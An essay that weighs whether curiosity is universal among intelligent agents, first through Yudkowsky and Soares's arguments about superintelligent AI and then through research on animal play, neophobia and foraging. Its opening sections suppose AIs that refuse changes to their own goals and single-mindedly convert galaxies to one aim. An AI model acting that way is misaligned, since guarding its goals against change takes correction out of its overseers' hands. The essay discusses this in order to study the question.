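The argument from evolution doesn't apply to machines, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) discuss in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*. They respond to the hope that a superintelligent AI would turn out well because it would inevitably have humanlike emotions and values, including a love of novelty. This hope rests on an argument that an agent must either delight in discovery or take no interest in anything new. On this argument, an uninterested agent would miss crucial facts and might die as a result, so a superintelligence that lacked the delight would add it to itself.

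Yudkowsky and Soares call this a false dilemma. They agree that animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge often proves valuable in ways nobody could foresee, but they argue that an agent could get the same benefits by estimating the value of information and investigating when the estimate is high enough. Soares made this point in an earlier post, *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He distinguishes curiosity as a set of useful behaviours, as an evolved drive and as something we care about for its own sake, which correspond to the weak, middle and strong claims here. He argues that even if an AI needs the behaviours, it won't necessarily care about curiosity.

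Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people's curiosity already varies with what has tended to be worth investigating. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes people very curious, discoloured soil makes them a little curious, and nobody wakes up curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. They are replying to the objection that curiosity can lead to discoveries that no calculation would seem to recommend, as when someone with no reason to think a patch of discoloured soil matters digs there out of curiosity and finds treasure.

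An AI could study past cases in which idle investigation proved useful and form a general concept of information that is useful for non-obvious reasons. It could then decide to check every squawk it hears, and to check odd patches of ground when doing so takes little effort. If one odd patch in a thousand hides something worth 500 hours of work, digging is worth half an hour on average, even when the AI has no reason to expect something under that particular patch. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such an AI could also correct its policy much faster than evolution corrects ours. Human curiosity evolved long before science, and people often find a story about Thor more appealing than the mathematics of lightning.

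The policy could also lead an AI to stop exploring. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try different ones. It might spend its first million years and a galaxy trying every plausible kind, never eating the same one twice, until further improvement would be negligible. Then it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would have no reason to mind the repetition, which would bore a human.

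This example fits the weak claim, because the AI looks for information as long as information can improve its choices. It also shows that an agent can explore a great deal without having a lasting taste for novelty. But the example depends on stipulating that the AI's judgement of each cheesecake stays the same after the first taste. If its tastes drifted, it would have to keep looking. It could also stop too soon if its starting beliefs were wrong, as AIXI does.

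### Whether a mind would add curiosity or remove it

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would give itself a sense of curiosity in order to enjoy discovery and be happier. They describe an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it redesigned itself to pursue happiness, it would be glad of the change afterwards. But it would reject the change because it also predicts fewer cubes, and it bases its decisions on the number of cubes. They compare this with a pill that would make a person care only about titanium cubes. The person would refuse to change back after taking it, but that is no reason to take it.

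Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would gain nothing from a thrill of discovery, and that the thrill might lead it to waste time on useless puzzles. They compare this to opening a car door, which people do to get into the car, without wishing for a drug that would make it delightful. They add that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

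They don't claim that every AI will end up this way. They concede that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, but they think these are very unlikely to match human curiosity exactly. They also accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

The replacement argument works only for an AI that doesn't already value its curiosity. By the logic of the titanium cubes example, an agent judges a change to itself by what it wants now. An AI that wants to find things out would foresee fewer discoveries after the change and would refuse it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in a footnote, where they limit the pressure for efficiency to AIs that don't "otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way". An AI that valued discovery among other things could also keep its curiosity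 and use calculation wherever its other goals were at stake.

The strong claim therefore depends mostly on whether intelligent agents come to value finding things out for its own sake, since an agent that did would normally want to keep that value. Having a drive is not enough, because an agent can have an urge it would gladly lose, as many smokers do. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute people's approval of their own curiosity to further machinery in the brain, and partly to culture.

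Humans often come to value for its own sake what evolution gave them as a means. One commenter on Soares's post would not be content to die even after having a million children, although the fear of death evolved because it helped people to reproduce. But humans are only one species with one kind of brain, so their example shows that a drive can turn into a value without showing that this usually happens.

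### Whether an agent can manage without a drive

An agent that can't calculate the exact value of information has to approximate it, but it can do so without a drive. Todd and Miller's foragers use rules of thumb, and the AI that digs up odd patches averages over similar cases.

It is harder to explain where those averages come from. Another commenter on Soares's post accepts that a superintelligence could produce curious behaviour by planning, but asks, "how do you get there?" A beginner has no record of which anomalies were worth checking and can't yet reason about which ones might be. A reward for novelty would get it started, and the commenter expects powerful AIs to have such a drive by default.

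A different commenter replies, in effect, that machines can start with knowledge learned elsewhere. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's brain, but a robotic cat can begin with a copy of a trained network. Robots could also pool their experiences or learn from video of people doing foolish things. Each could even act with complete confidence on a different hypothesis, and the others could learn from whether it succeeded or was destroyed. None of these robots would have to be curious. Still, somebody has to train the first network, and the human record it learns from exists partly because people were curious. A drive to be curious therefore seems most likely in a learner that starts with little knowledge and can't copy anyone else's, which is true of many animals but only some machines.

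It is debatable whether an AI with a general policy of checking anomalies lacks a drive to investigate. It would dig up an odd patch of ground just as a curious person would. Their behavior should differ once investigating stops being useful. An agent that investigates for later benefits should stop when it has good evidence that there won't be any, whereas a curious agent should continue until the novelty wears off. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to present anomalies that are new but useless to investigate, for instance by burying them at a site that the agent knows a flood is about to destroy.

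A policy can also become a drive. Reconsidering it takes time, so an agent may follow it for long periods without checking that it is still useful, and a network whose training has ended may be unable to revise it at all. Human instincts about what to investigate have a similar history, since Yudkowsky and Soares say we have them because they worked for our ancestors. If an agent investigates whatever is new regardless of any expected benefit, it seems reasonable to call that a curiosity drive, whether it came from evolution or training. Yudkowsky and Soares's concession therefore leaves more room for the middle claim than their title suggests, although it doesn't make a drive inevitable.

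### Which claims are in dispute

Both sides accept the weak claim. It would be doubtful if agents that did well in uncertain worlds regularly passed up information that was easy to get and could have improved their choices.

Todd and Miller don't deny any of the three claims, but their argument directly supports only the weak one, and only for evolved minds. The argument would be weaker if octopuses, insects and mammals that live on patchy food searched for it in unrelated ways. The further step from foraging to a curiosity drive would be doubtful if clever animals that forage efficiently ignored everything except food, mates and threats. McShea's position suggests that we shouldn't expect the drive to be universal even among evolved minds, and finding it in many separate lineages would be evidence against that position.

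Yudkowsky and Soares deny the strong claim, and they deny that every capable machine must satisfy the middle one. The most damaging evidence against their view would be if AIs trained in different ways, and rewarded only for success at tasks, regularly gave something up to learn facts they couldn't use, especially if those AIs could remove the tendency but kept it even though it hindered their other goals. A single curious AI wouldn't refute them, because they call passionless calculation only the most likely outcome. They are more confident that AIs won't care about the human kind of curiosity, but that prediction is hard to test, since almost any drive a machine had would differ from the human one in some way.

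## Which animals play

If a curiosity drive has evolved many times, it might show in play, though an animal can also play without finding anything out. An animal at play spends energy on something that brings it no food, mate or shelter, so some other motive must keep it going. Berlyne observed that playful and exploratory behaviour appears too early in life for animals to have learned to associate it with meeting other needs (Nagel, 2023, *Knowledge and surprise*).

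### What counts as play

Burghardt's five criteria are the standard test for play. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) explain what each criterion excludes.

- The behaviour isn't fully functional where it occurs. This excludes handling an object to get food, a mate or shelter.
- It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself. This excludes anything an animal does only because food has followed it before.
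- It differs in form from the useful behaviour it resembles. A bee that probes an object as it would probe a flower is probably looking for nectar.
- The animal repeats it, but not in a fixed pattern. This excludes one-off accidents and habitual tics.
- The animal starts it when relaxed. This excludes the pacing and rocking of stressed zoo animals.

An experiment at the Seattle Aquarium is a good borderline case of play. Toomey's *"She's Bouncing the Ball!" On the Uncanny Way Octopuses Play* describes how Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson gave eight young giant Pacific octopuses ten 30-minute sessions each with plastic pill bottles that floated just below the surface. All eight pressed a sucker against a bottle, curled an arm around it or held it to the mouth. Two also squirted water at a bottle, sending it across or around the tank and back, and one of them did this at least 16 times.

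Holding the bottle to the mouth fails the first criterion, because the octopus may be checking whether the bottle is food. A single squirt fails too, since octopuses use the same jet to drive off scavenging fish and reject food they dislike. The repeated squirting is harder to classify. Toomey argues that the two octopuses weren't trying to get rid of the bottle, because they had found a way to make it return. But the tank's current would also return the bottle to an octopus that wanted it gone, and the octopus would then squirt it again. Discover describes the push as gentle, which makes irritation less likely. A better test would be to give the octopuses a way to remove the bottle for good and see whether they use it.

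### Mammals, birds and octopuses

Biologists usually distinguish social play, such as play fighting, from play with objects and from locomotor play, such as running and leaping for no apparent reason. According to *The evolutionary origins of play revisited* (2009), most if not all groups of mammals play, and so do some birds. Macaques handle stones over and over, and otters juggle them. Rats come to prefer a place where they have played with other rats, which suggests they find play rewarding.

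Groups of mammals with larger brains are more likely to include playful species, but the relationship generally disappears when researchers compare individual species. Some rodents have elaborate play fights, for example, and others don't play at all.

Octopuses are a harder test of how widespread play is, because their ancestors separated from ours about 670 million years ago. In *When do octopuses play?*, Kuba, Byrne and colleagues (2006) gave 14 common octopuses two Lego objects and two kinds of food on seven consecutive days. Nine of them showed play-like behaviour with the Lego. The experimenters varied hunger by feeding the animals either 2 or 24 hours beforehand, but hunger, age and sex made no significant difference. The octopuses explored the objects first, and most of the play-like behaviour came on days three to six.

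In *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses*, Jarmoluk and Pelled (2025) report on nine wild-caught adults. Three of them learned to unscrew the cap of a test tube to reach a shrimp, and all three later played with the loose cap. An octopus would release it into the current, catch it as it floated past, pull it in and release it again, more than five times in a row. An association with shrimp probably doesn't explain the cap's appeal, because it should have made the tube at least as appealing, and none of the nine played with the tube.

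Still, the sample was tiny, and the observers saw only eight episodes of play. Only octopuses that had learned to open the tube got a cap, so nobody knows whether the other six would have played with one. Jarmoluk and Pelled also note that the three players were often active in the daytime and approached their handlers, whereas octopuses that stayed in their dens showed no signs of play.

### Fishes and reptiles

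Burghardt supplied some of the best-known cases of play outside mammals and birds. In 1996 he and two colleagues described Pigface, a Nile softshell turtle at the National Zoo in Washington that pushed balls around its tank and swam through a hoop. Turtles are cold-blooded and don't raise their young, so Pigface is a counterexample to the idea that play requires warm blood and long parental care. But the keepers had introduced the objects because Pigface was clawing and biting itself, and it did so less afterwards. The activity may therefore have been a relief from stress, which makes the fifth criterion difficult to apply.

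In 2015 Burghardt, Vladimir Dinets and James Murphy reported that cichlid fish repeatedly struck an aquarium thermometer with a weighted base, which swung upright after each blow. These fish defend territories and may have been attacking the thermometer as they would a rival. But rivals usually retreat or fight back, and the thermometer did neither, so fish that kept returning to it may have enjoyed the way it bounced back. In the same year another team described object play in thick-toed geckos during a spaceflight. These reports show that such behaviour can occur in fishes and reptiles, but they cover too few animals, all of them captive, to establish how common it is.

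### Bees and flies

The most thorough evidence of play in an invertebrate comes from bumblebees. Galpayage Dona and colleagues connected a nest to a feeding area by a clear path, with nine loose wooden balls on one side and nine fixed balls on the other. Over 18 days, at three hours a day, 45 bees left the path and rolled balls 910 times. One bee did so 117 times. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two areas about equally often. Afterwards, they entered the area with loose balls 1,467 times and the area with fixed balls 952 times.

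The balls never produced food, and no bee extended its tongue towards one. The bees rolled them in all directions and often carried on after reaching a wall, so they probably weren't clearing the path. Males tried to mate with females 16 times but never with a ball. Females rolled balls most when they were a few days old and foraged more as they grew older, which is further evidence that they weren't rolling balls to find food.

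In a second experiment, the researchers checked whether young bees rolled more balls only because balls were new to them. They introduced balls to bees of different ages. Eleven of 13 bees aged three days or less rolled balls, compared with 14 of 33 bees aged ten days or more. The young bees averaged 11 rolls and the older bees 4.

The third experiment tested whether rolling was rewarding. For two days, 42 bees reached their food through a chamber that was sometimes yellow and sometimes blue, and only one colour came with balls. When the bees later chose between two empty chambers, the colour that had come with balls attracted them more than it otherwise would have. This is good evidence that the bees had liked something about the chamber with balls, but it doesn't show that they liked rolling them, because the other chamber had been empty. A chamber with fixed balls would have been a better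 comparison, although the first experiment had already shown a preference for loose ones. Fruit flies may have the opposite preference. In a 2025 study by Kenichi Iwasaki and colleagues, flies that repeatedly handled spheres learned to prefer immobile ones.

In *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025) gave flies access to a small carousel. Some spontaneously avoided it, while others returned repeatedly and stayed for long periods. According to Northumbria University, the team analysed about seven years of footage in total because it had to wait for the flies to act on their own. The flies that kept returning rarely got on by accident. A low glass dome stopped flies from flying onto the carousel, and Leipzig University (2025) reports that the researchers could distinguish a deliberate walk onto it from an uncoordinated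 jump.

Together with the octopuses, these insects make it very doubtful that play requires a large vertebrate brain.

### How many times play evolved

Biologists disagree about whether play is common. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, says play can be observed in most vertebrates. But in Knowable Magazine's *Why animals play*, Sergio Pellis, a neuroscientist who studies play, calls it somewhat rare, and the article notes that nobody expects rattlesnakes or bullfrogs to be playful. Both claims could be right, since a large group of animals counts as playful even if most of its species never play.

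There is also no agreement on how many times play evolved independently. Pellis, Burghardt and colleagues conclude in *Modeling play* that it arose multiple times, and Burghardt, Pellis and colleagues still see a need in *Animal play and evolution* for advances in reconstructing its history. In a narrower phylogenetic analysis, *Despotism trumps phylogeny in explaining suppression of play among adults*, Francesconi, Gamba and colleagues (2026) compared adult social play in 37 primate species and found that a despotic social style explains its absence better than ancestry does. They don't reconstruct when play first arose.

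We can estimate a rough minimum number of times play evolved without fully reconstructing its evolutionary history. Kuba and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that octopuses and vertebrates inherited play from a common ancestor, because that ancestor may not have had the cognitive capacity for it. If insects also didn't inherit play from an ancestor they share with either group, play evolved at least three times. *The Evolution of Playfulness, Play and Play-Like Phenomena* suggests that birds, fishes, turtles and octopuses may each have evolved it separately from mammals, which would make six origins with insects included. But several of those origins are conjectures, and one good study of a neglected group could raise or lower the count.

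Counting playful species would greatly exaggerate the evidence, since related species aren't independent cases. CARTA's *Adult Play* describes one hypothesis that the common ancestor of living primates already played. If so, the 37 primates would count as one case of play evolving and many cases of it persisting.

The list of animals known to play also depends on where researchers have looked. The chapter *Learning from play in octopus* identified only four papers on exploration and play in octopuses, covering two of more than 300 species. Nobody has reported play in deep-sea octopuses, but few people have had a chance to see it. Most studies of invertebrates, fishes and reptiles took place in captivity, where animals have regular meals, no predators and little to do. Captive animals may play more than their wild relatives, or less if captivity distresses them.

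### Why animals might play

Play can be dangerous for wild animals. Aeon's *How evolution favoured costly and frivolous animal play* reports that of 26 seal pups that died while the biologist Robert Harcourt was observing them, 22 were playing when sea lions attacked. Natural selection would normally remove such a dangerous habit unless it brought some benefit.

The oldest explanation for play is practice. A young animal that wrestles and pounces now may fight and hunt better later. This would explain why play is most common in the young and why different kinds appear at different ages, which *The practicality of practice* notes in Cuvier's gazelles and South American fur seals. Bumblebees also fit this explanation, since they have to learn to handle flowers, and they roll balls most just before they start to forage in earnest.

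Direct tests have been less encouraging. In 2005 Lynda Sharpe found that wild meerkats that had play-fought more were no more likely to win serious fights later. In 2020 Allison and colleagues found that otters that often juggled stones were no faster at getting food out of puzzles. Knowable Magazine quotes the psychologist Laura Schulz on children's pretend play: "You can’t say that kids who play more are smarter". But Robert and Johanna Fagen found that Alaskan brown bear cubs that played more were more likely to survive. This may be because healthy cubs play more, although the Fagens tried to allow for differences in condition.

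Marek Spinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed in 2001 that mammals play to train for the unexpected. An animal that spins, tumbles or lets a weaker partner pin it down loses control on purpose, and so learns to recover its footing and composure. On this account, researchers who test whether play improves fighting or hunting may be measuring the wrong skill. Triphan and colleagues have a related idea about their flies. A fly on a carousel feels motion that it didn't cause, which may help its brain predict the sensations its own movements produce. Triphan's team says the idea can now be tested in flies. For mammals, the evidence is mostly what play looks like, and a convincing test would have to show that playful animals later cope better with accidents than less playful ones.

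According to Burghardt's surplus resource theory, animals play when they have spare energy and time. Young mammals have both because their mothers feed and protect them, whereas a hatchling lizard needs its energy and time to survive. Sharpe's meerkat study supports the theory, because the meerkats played more when her team gave them extra food. The evidence from octopuses and otters is less clear. Jarmoluk and Pelled's octopuses ate before they played, but Kuba and colleagues found that 24 hours without food had no effect on play, and Allison's otters juggled more when they were hungry. The theory also does not explain what play is good for. *Modeling play* separates how play began from what it does now, so play could have started as a harmless use of spare energy and acquired benefits later.

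The psychologist Alison Gopnik connects play with the choice between exploring and exploiting. A long, protected childhood lets a young animal try unlikely options while its parents bear the consequences of its mistakes. As an adult, it can use what it learned. Junyi Chu and Schulz add that children at play invent problems they don't need to solve. In one of their experiments, children told to fetch something took the easy way, but children who were playing often chose a harder one. Chu and Schulz suggest that pursuing arbitrary goals helps children come up with new ideas and plans, a benefit that intelligence tests might miss.

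This account fits species with long childhoods, such as apes, much better than it fits octopuses. An octopus mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, so her young have no protected childhood. Adult octopuses also play about as readily as younger ones. The seal pups show that childhood isn't always a safe time to experiment either.

### Whether playing animals are finding things out

Of these accounts, only Gopnik's makes exploration the main purpose of play. An animal could practise a pounce it has already mastered, or burn off spare energy, without learning anything new. Widespread play is therefore weaker evidence for a widespread curiosity drive than it might seem.

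The timing of play is also evidence that animals don't play simply because they like new things. The octopuses played mainly after several days of exploring the Lego, and the bees rolled more balls over the first few days before losing interest. If novelty were the reward, they should have played most when they first met the objects. Animals' first responses to new objects are a better measure of their attraction to novelty, but they are a separate subject.

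Mather still sees curiosity in this play. She compares the octopus with its bottle to a person bouncing a ball, who is "trying to figure out what you can do with the ball". An animal might need to know what an object is before it can investigate its uses, so play could come late and still be a search for information. The bumblebee results support this idea only weakly, because the bees rolled the balls no faster with experience. But speed is a crude measure of what a bee might learn from a ball, and nobody has tested whether bees stop rolling balls once they can predict how the balls will move.

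## Which animals approach new things and which avoid them

An animal's first response to an unfamiliar object is easier to compare across species than its play, because experimenters can show each animal much the same object and time its response. Researchers mostly measure how long the animal takes to approach or touch the object, how long it takes to start eating familiar food beside the object, and how long it handles the object.

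The feeding test measures neophobia, since an animal that wants its food but hesitates to eat near a new object is presumably wary. Some animals are slow to eat anyway, so researchers subtract the time an animal takes to start eating when no new object is present. Handling time is closer to a measure of neophilia. Approach time reflects both, since an animal may be slow because it is afraid or because it isn't interested.

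An animal can be both neophobic and neophilic, like a bird that waits ten minutes and then takes a new object apart, or neither, like one that ignores the object and eats at once. Mettke-Hofmann (2020) therefore treats neophobia and neophilia as independent motivations rather than opposite ends of one scale, with neophobia protecting an animal from danger and neophilia leading it to gather information. Brown (2017), in *Watch a Parrot Use a Touchscreen*, describes a study of parrots and crows that gives some experimental support for separating them. The more neophobic birds explored as much as the others, but at different times.

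### Surveys of many species

In 1966 Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges published a survey of more than 200 zoo animals from over 100 species. According to Improbable Research's *How curious is the kangaroo (and other animals)* (2015), they offered each animal wooden blocks, steel chain, wooden dowels, rubber tubing and a crumpled paper ball, roughly scaled to its size. They recorded when the animal looked at the objects or touched them on purpose. Primates and carnivores responded most and reptiles least.

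Sambrook and Buchanan-Smith, in *Control and complexity in novel object enrichment*, interpret these differences as broadly ecological, since carnivores and primates investigated more than herbivores. Hunters have to search for hidden prey, while grazers often have food within reach. But chains and dowels also suit animals with hands or a strong bite, and a wooden block may offer little to a snake that investigates by scent. Nobody had replicated the survey by 2015. In *Curious creatures*, a later study of six zoo species, Barbary sheep and red-tailed black cockatoos didn't interact with the objects. The researchers couldn't tell whether these animals lacked curiosity or the objects didn't appeal to them.

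The largest standardised comparison covers only birds. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, tested 1,439 birds from 136 species through ManyBirds, a collaboration of 77 institutions. Each bird found familiar food in its usual bowl, sometimes alone and sometimes beside a partly shiny object in blue, yellow, green and red. The objects were a third to half the size of the bird and had no eye-like parts, since these might have suggested a predator. Birds tested again about two weeks later behaved fairly consistently, so the test measures more than a bird's temporary state.

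Diet and migration were the most reliable predictors. Miller and colleagues sorted food into seven categories and found that each extra category in a species' diet shortened the delay caused by the object by about 62 seconds (95% credible interval 13 to 109). Species that don't migrate delayed about 136 seconds less than migrants, but the interval runs from 6 to 275 seconds, so the true difference could be small. Neither body mass nor living in places that people have altered made a detectable difference. The last result is surprising because *Development of cognition in corvids* reports that, in an earlier comparison of ten crow-family species, those that used urban habitats were less neophobic.

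Miller and colleagues also report that domesticated species and species that use many habitats were less neophobic. These effects are less certain, because they appeared only when the team analysed the raw times instead of the differences between conditions, and the published estimates for both appear to show the opposite.

Diet could affect neophobia, or the other way around. A bird that eats many kinds of food has more to gain from checking an unfamiliar object, since the object may be edible. Alternatively, neophobia may come first and narrow the diet. *Relationships between juvenile object exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds* describes the Neophobia Threshold Hypothesis, according to which young birds are attracted to new things but become neophobic as they mature, and the more neophobic adults keep more closely to what they came to prefer when young. Researchers can't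 tell which came first from a survey of living species.

Great apes are an exception to the rule about diet. Forss (2019), in *Differences in novel food response between Pongo*, notes that all of them except the gorilla eat a great variety of foods, yet they are rather neophobic in the wild. A broad diet gives an animal more reason to investigate new things, but those things can still be dangerous.

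Diet may also affect how an animal explores. In 2002 Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues compared 61 species of parrot. Species that ate more insects were more neophobic, and those that ate more leaves were less so. Species that ate more fruit approached new objects sooner, whereas species that ate more nuts explored them for longer. The benefits and risks of exploring for each food can explain this pattern. Fruit ripens in scattered places, so fruit-eaters benefit from checking new things quickly, while nut-eaters benefit from persistence. Insect-eaters may need more caution because some insects sting or are poisonous. Different foods predicted different measures, which is another reason to treat neophilia and neophobia separately.

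### Birds that stay and birds that move on

Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues (2012), in *Residency and a broad feeding spectrum are related to extensive spatial exploration*, compared ten species of parrot. Nomadic species spent less time exploring a new space than resident ones and took longer to start touching things with their bills, even though nomads often find themselves in unfamiliar places. Each pair lived in an aviary for at least ten days. The researchers then removed a panel on either side, which opened up two unfamiliar aviaries with no food in them, and for six hours watched whichever bird entered first.

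Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues explain this by how long each bird can use what it learns. A resident may be inspecting a future breeding site, so details of perches and nest holes could matter to it for years. A nomad will soon leave, and the rich food patches it follows are easy to see without close inspection. This is consistent with the value of information, which is higher for an agent with more choices left to make. The same team had earlier found that resident Sardinian warblers explored an unfamiliar place in more detail than migratory garden warblers, which may stay at a stopover for only a few days.

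Still, ten species are too few to separate the effect of mobility from the effects of traits that go with it. The nomadic parrots also tended to have narrower diets, which could account for some of the difference. Before the study, the researchers thought that nomads might explore less because they leave soon, or just as much because they must decide whether to breed at a new site. The result favours one version of the cost-benefit account over another, but a different result would not have refuted the whole account.

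The account also predicts that island birds will explore boldly. *Niche expansion and exploratory behaviour on islands* points out that islands typically have fewer predators and competitors than the mainland, which leaves vacant niches. An island bird therefore risks less by investigating something new and may gain more, so boldness on islands wouldn't show whether danger or opportunity mattered more.

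### Wild and captive orangutans

Animals of the same species can respond differently to new things depending on their circumstances, which comparisons between species leave out. Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015), in *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, showed the same new objects to orangutans in zoos and in the forests of Borneo and Sumatra. In the forests, they put the objects on platforms in the canopy and filmed with motion-triggered cameras. The zoo orangutans approached the objects immediately. The wild orangutans gradually came closer as the objects became familiar, but avoided touching them during many encounters over several months.

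Captive animals are safer and have more time and energy to spare, and either could explain why they respond to new things differently from wild animals. Studying how orangutans treat familiar objects helps separate the two explanations, because these objects shouldn't frighten them in either setting. In *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025) recorded about 12,000 occasions on which Sumatran orangutans handled and inspected objects in daily life, excluding feeding and nest building. Zoo orangutans did this more often, although most of the objects were familiar to them, so a lack of fear can't be the whole explanation. They also used 123 different exploratory actions, compared with 63 in the wild. Part of that gap must come from the variety of objects in a zoo, but zoo orangutans used more actions even with natural objects found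 in both places.

The age pattern suggests that free time matters. Wild orangutans almost stopped exploring at about eight, when their mothers wean them and they have to feed themselves, while zoo orangutans explored a great deal at that age. The difference was smaller before the age of four, when young orangutans in both settings still live partly on milk. A typical bout of exploration lasted 30 seconds in both settings. But having free hands may also matter, because zoo orangutans spend more time on the ground, where they don't need to hold on to a branch.

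Field studies give mixed evidence on whether spare energy encourages exploration. Laumer and colleagues cite a field experiment in which wild orangutans looked at new objects more when food was plentiful. *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity* mentions experiments in which wild chimpanzees were more likely to explore a new foraging problem when they were short of energy. The results may be compatible, because a hungry chimpanzee has more reason to work on a puzzle that may contain food. An object that offers no food is a better test of whether hunger suppresses curiosity.

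Safety and free time may not be enough to make an orangutan curious if it grew up in the forest. Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017), in *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, tested 103 captive orangutans in zoos and rehabilitation stations. The few that had spent their entire immature period in the forest were slow to touch new food and objects or didn't respond at all. They also showed little interest in an unfamiliar person, however long they had lived at the station. Damerius and colleagues suggest that contact with people changes orangutans only at an early age, but the study had too few forest-raised animals to establish a sensitive period.

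Across the whole group, animals that were more interested in people explored a honey puzzle in more varied ways, and this interest accounted for about 11% of the variation. It didn't predict how quickly an animal touched a new toy. Damerius, Graber and colleagues (2017) tested 61 orangutans in another study, *Curiosity boosts orang-utan problem-solving ability*, and found that both human care and living with other orangutans encouraged a curious style.

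Forss and Schuppli's team had already proposed that orangutans prefer to learn from others which new things are worth attention. A young orangutan in the forest watches its mother, and in a zoo it can also watch keepers, who often handle strange objects without harm. van Schaik, Burkart and colleagues (2016), in *The reluctant innovator*, argue that young orangutans avoid exploring alone and acquire virtually all their learned skills through exploration that others prompt. If so, a wild orangutan that refuses to touch a strange object is still willing to learn, but relies on others as a safer source of information.

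Orangutans therefore seem to have a capacity for curiosity that wild conditions mostly suppress and that safety, free time and early experience bring out. If we had studied them only in the forest, we would probably have classified them as incurious. Other species show something similar. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* describes captive spotted hyenas as less neophobic and more exploratory than wild ones.

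This is some evidence for the middle claim, that information-seeking animals have a curiosity drive. Exploring has fewer downsides in a zoo, but knowledge also has fewer benefits there, since the food arrives anyway. An orangutan that investigated only when it expected a useful result might well explore less in a zoo than in the forest. The increase is easier to explain if orangutans have a drive to explore that fear and hunger normally hold back. But zoos often hide food in objects to keep their animals occupied, so an orangutan may learn that odd things are worth opening. We would need to test orangutans that had never found food this way to rule that out.

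### How a worm searches

The roundworm *C. elegans* seeks information with a far simpler nervous system than a bird's or an ape's. When it loses its food, it searches nearby and then abruptly ranges further. Calhoun, Chalasani and Sharpee (2014), in *Maximally informative foraging by Caenorhabditis elegans*, asked whether an animal that gathered information optimally would do the same.

Their simulated worm starts with a belief about where food is likely to be, centred on a nearby point. At each step, it moves in the direction that it expects to yield the most information about the food's location. Smelling nothing is informative too, because it makes it less likely that food is near. If $p_t$ is the probability that there is food nearby, then after a step with no scent Bayes's rule gives

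$$p_{t+1}=p_t\,\frac{P(\text{no scent}\mid\text{food nearby})}{P(\text{no scent})}$$

Suppose a worm starts out 99% sure that food is nearby, and that if food is there, each minute of searching has a 50% chance of detecting it. After three minutes without a scent, the worm should still be 93% sure. After seven minutes this falls to 44%, and after ten to 9%. Because its confidence falls slowly at first and then quickly, the simulated worm circles locally and then abruptly heads straight out.

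Calhoun and colleagues adjusted three parameters to match where real worms ended their local search. The model then also reproduced how long the searches lasted, without further adjustment. They compared it with chemotaxis, in which a worm turns in response to changes in scent. Chemotaxis predicts that a worm taken from diluted food will turn less, because the drop in scent is smaller. In the experiment, the concentration of the food did not affect how much the worms turned.

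However, a worm could behave in much the same way without calculating any probabilities. In the example above, the odds that food is elsewhere double with every minute without a scent, so the worm could simply leave after ten minutes. Calhoun and colleagues found that a signal that builds up steadily to a threshold approximates their model well, which is how a network of only three neurons could run the search. Madirolas, Al-Asmar and colleagues (2023), in *Caenorhabditis elegans foraging patterns follow a simple rule of thumb*, also favour a simple explanation of the worm's foraging.

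A timer would ignore food concentration too, so the dilution experiment counts against chemotaxis but not against a timer. Varying how widely food is spread would be more informative, because an information-maximising worm that expects widely spread food should search locally for longer, whereas a fixed timer wouldn't change. Calhoun and colleagues suggest that worms could learn the right setting from experience. Either way, evolution can produce nearly ideal information-gathering in an animal that doesn't know it is gathering information.

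### Animals that stay put

A claim about all life also has to cover animals that can't approach anything. An adult barnacle is cemented to one spot, but its larva walks over surfaces and tests them before attaching. The barnacle stops exploring once it has made a choice it can't reverse. That fits the weak claim, which applies only while an agent still has a choice that information might change.

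Ambush predators can move but gain by keeping still. A rattlesnake may wait in one place for many hours, and inspecting a strange object would use energy and might reveal the snake to prey. We should therefore expect it to score close to zero on most tests with new objects. It still has to choose a good place to wait and decide when to leave a poor one, but a simple rule could handle both. Such animals count against the claim that all animals are attracted to novelty. They count less against the weak claim, because a snake that ignores a wooden block may not be missing anything useful.

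### How far costs and benefits explain the pattern

Together, the surveys support the view that how much an animal explores reflects the benefits and risks of exploring, which depend on its diet, the dangers it faces and its way of life. They don't support the view that cleverer animals are always more curious, since wild orangutans are among the most cautious animals researchers have tested.

The account is strongest for birds, but 90% of the birds in the ManyBirds study lived in captivity. Captivity may well affect boldness much more in some species than in others, which would distort the comparison between them. Webster and Lefebvre (2001) offer some reassurance. They tested grackles, bullfinches and two species of dove on feeding near a new object, getting used to a new food patch and solving a food puzzle, and all three tests gave similar results in the field and in captivity. But they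 compared only a few species, and life in captivity differs less from life in the wild for those species than for orangutans.

Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that no object is equally strange to every species. A bird that eats bright fruit, for example, may be attracted to a red and yellow object by its colors rather than its novelty.

Shared ancestry also complicates these comparisons, as it does when counting playful species. Laumer and colleagues note that the tendency to explore objects by hand increases from lemurs and their relatives through monkeys to great apes. This pattern closely follows the primate family tree, so the great apes may count as only one case. The ManyBirds analysis accounts for ancestry statistically. Glickman and Sroges worked before such methods were available, and they compared primates, carnivores and reptiles, which represent only a few branches of the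 tree and differ in much more than diet.

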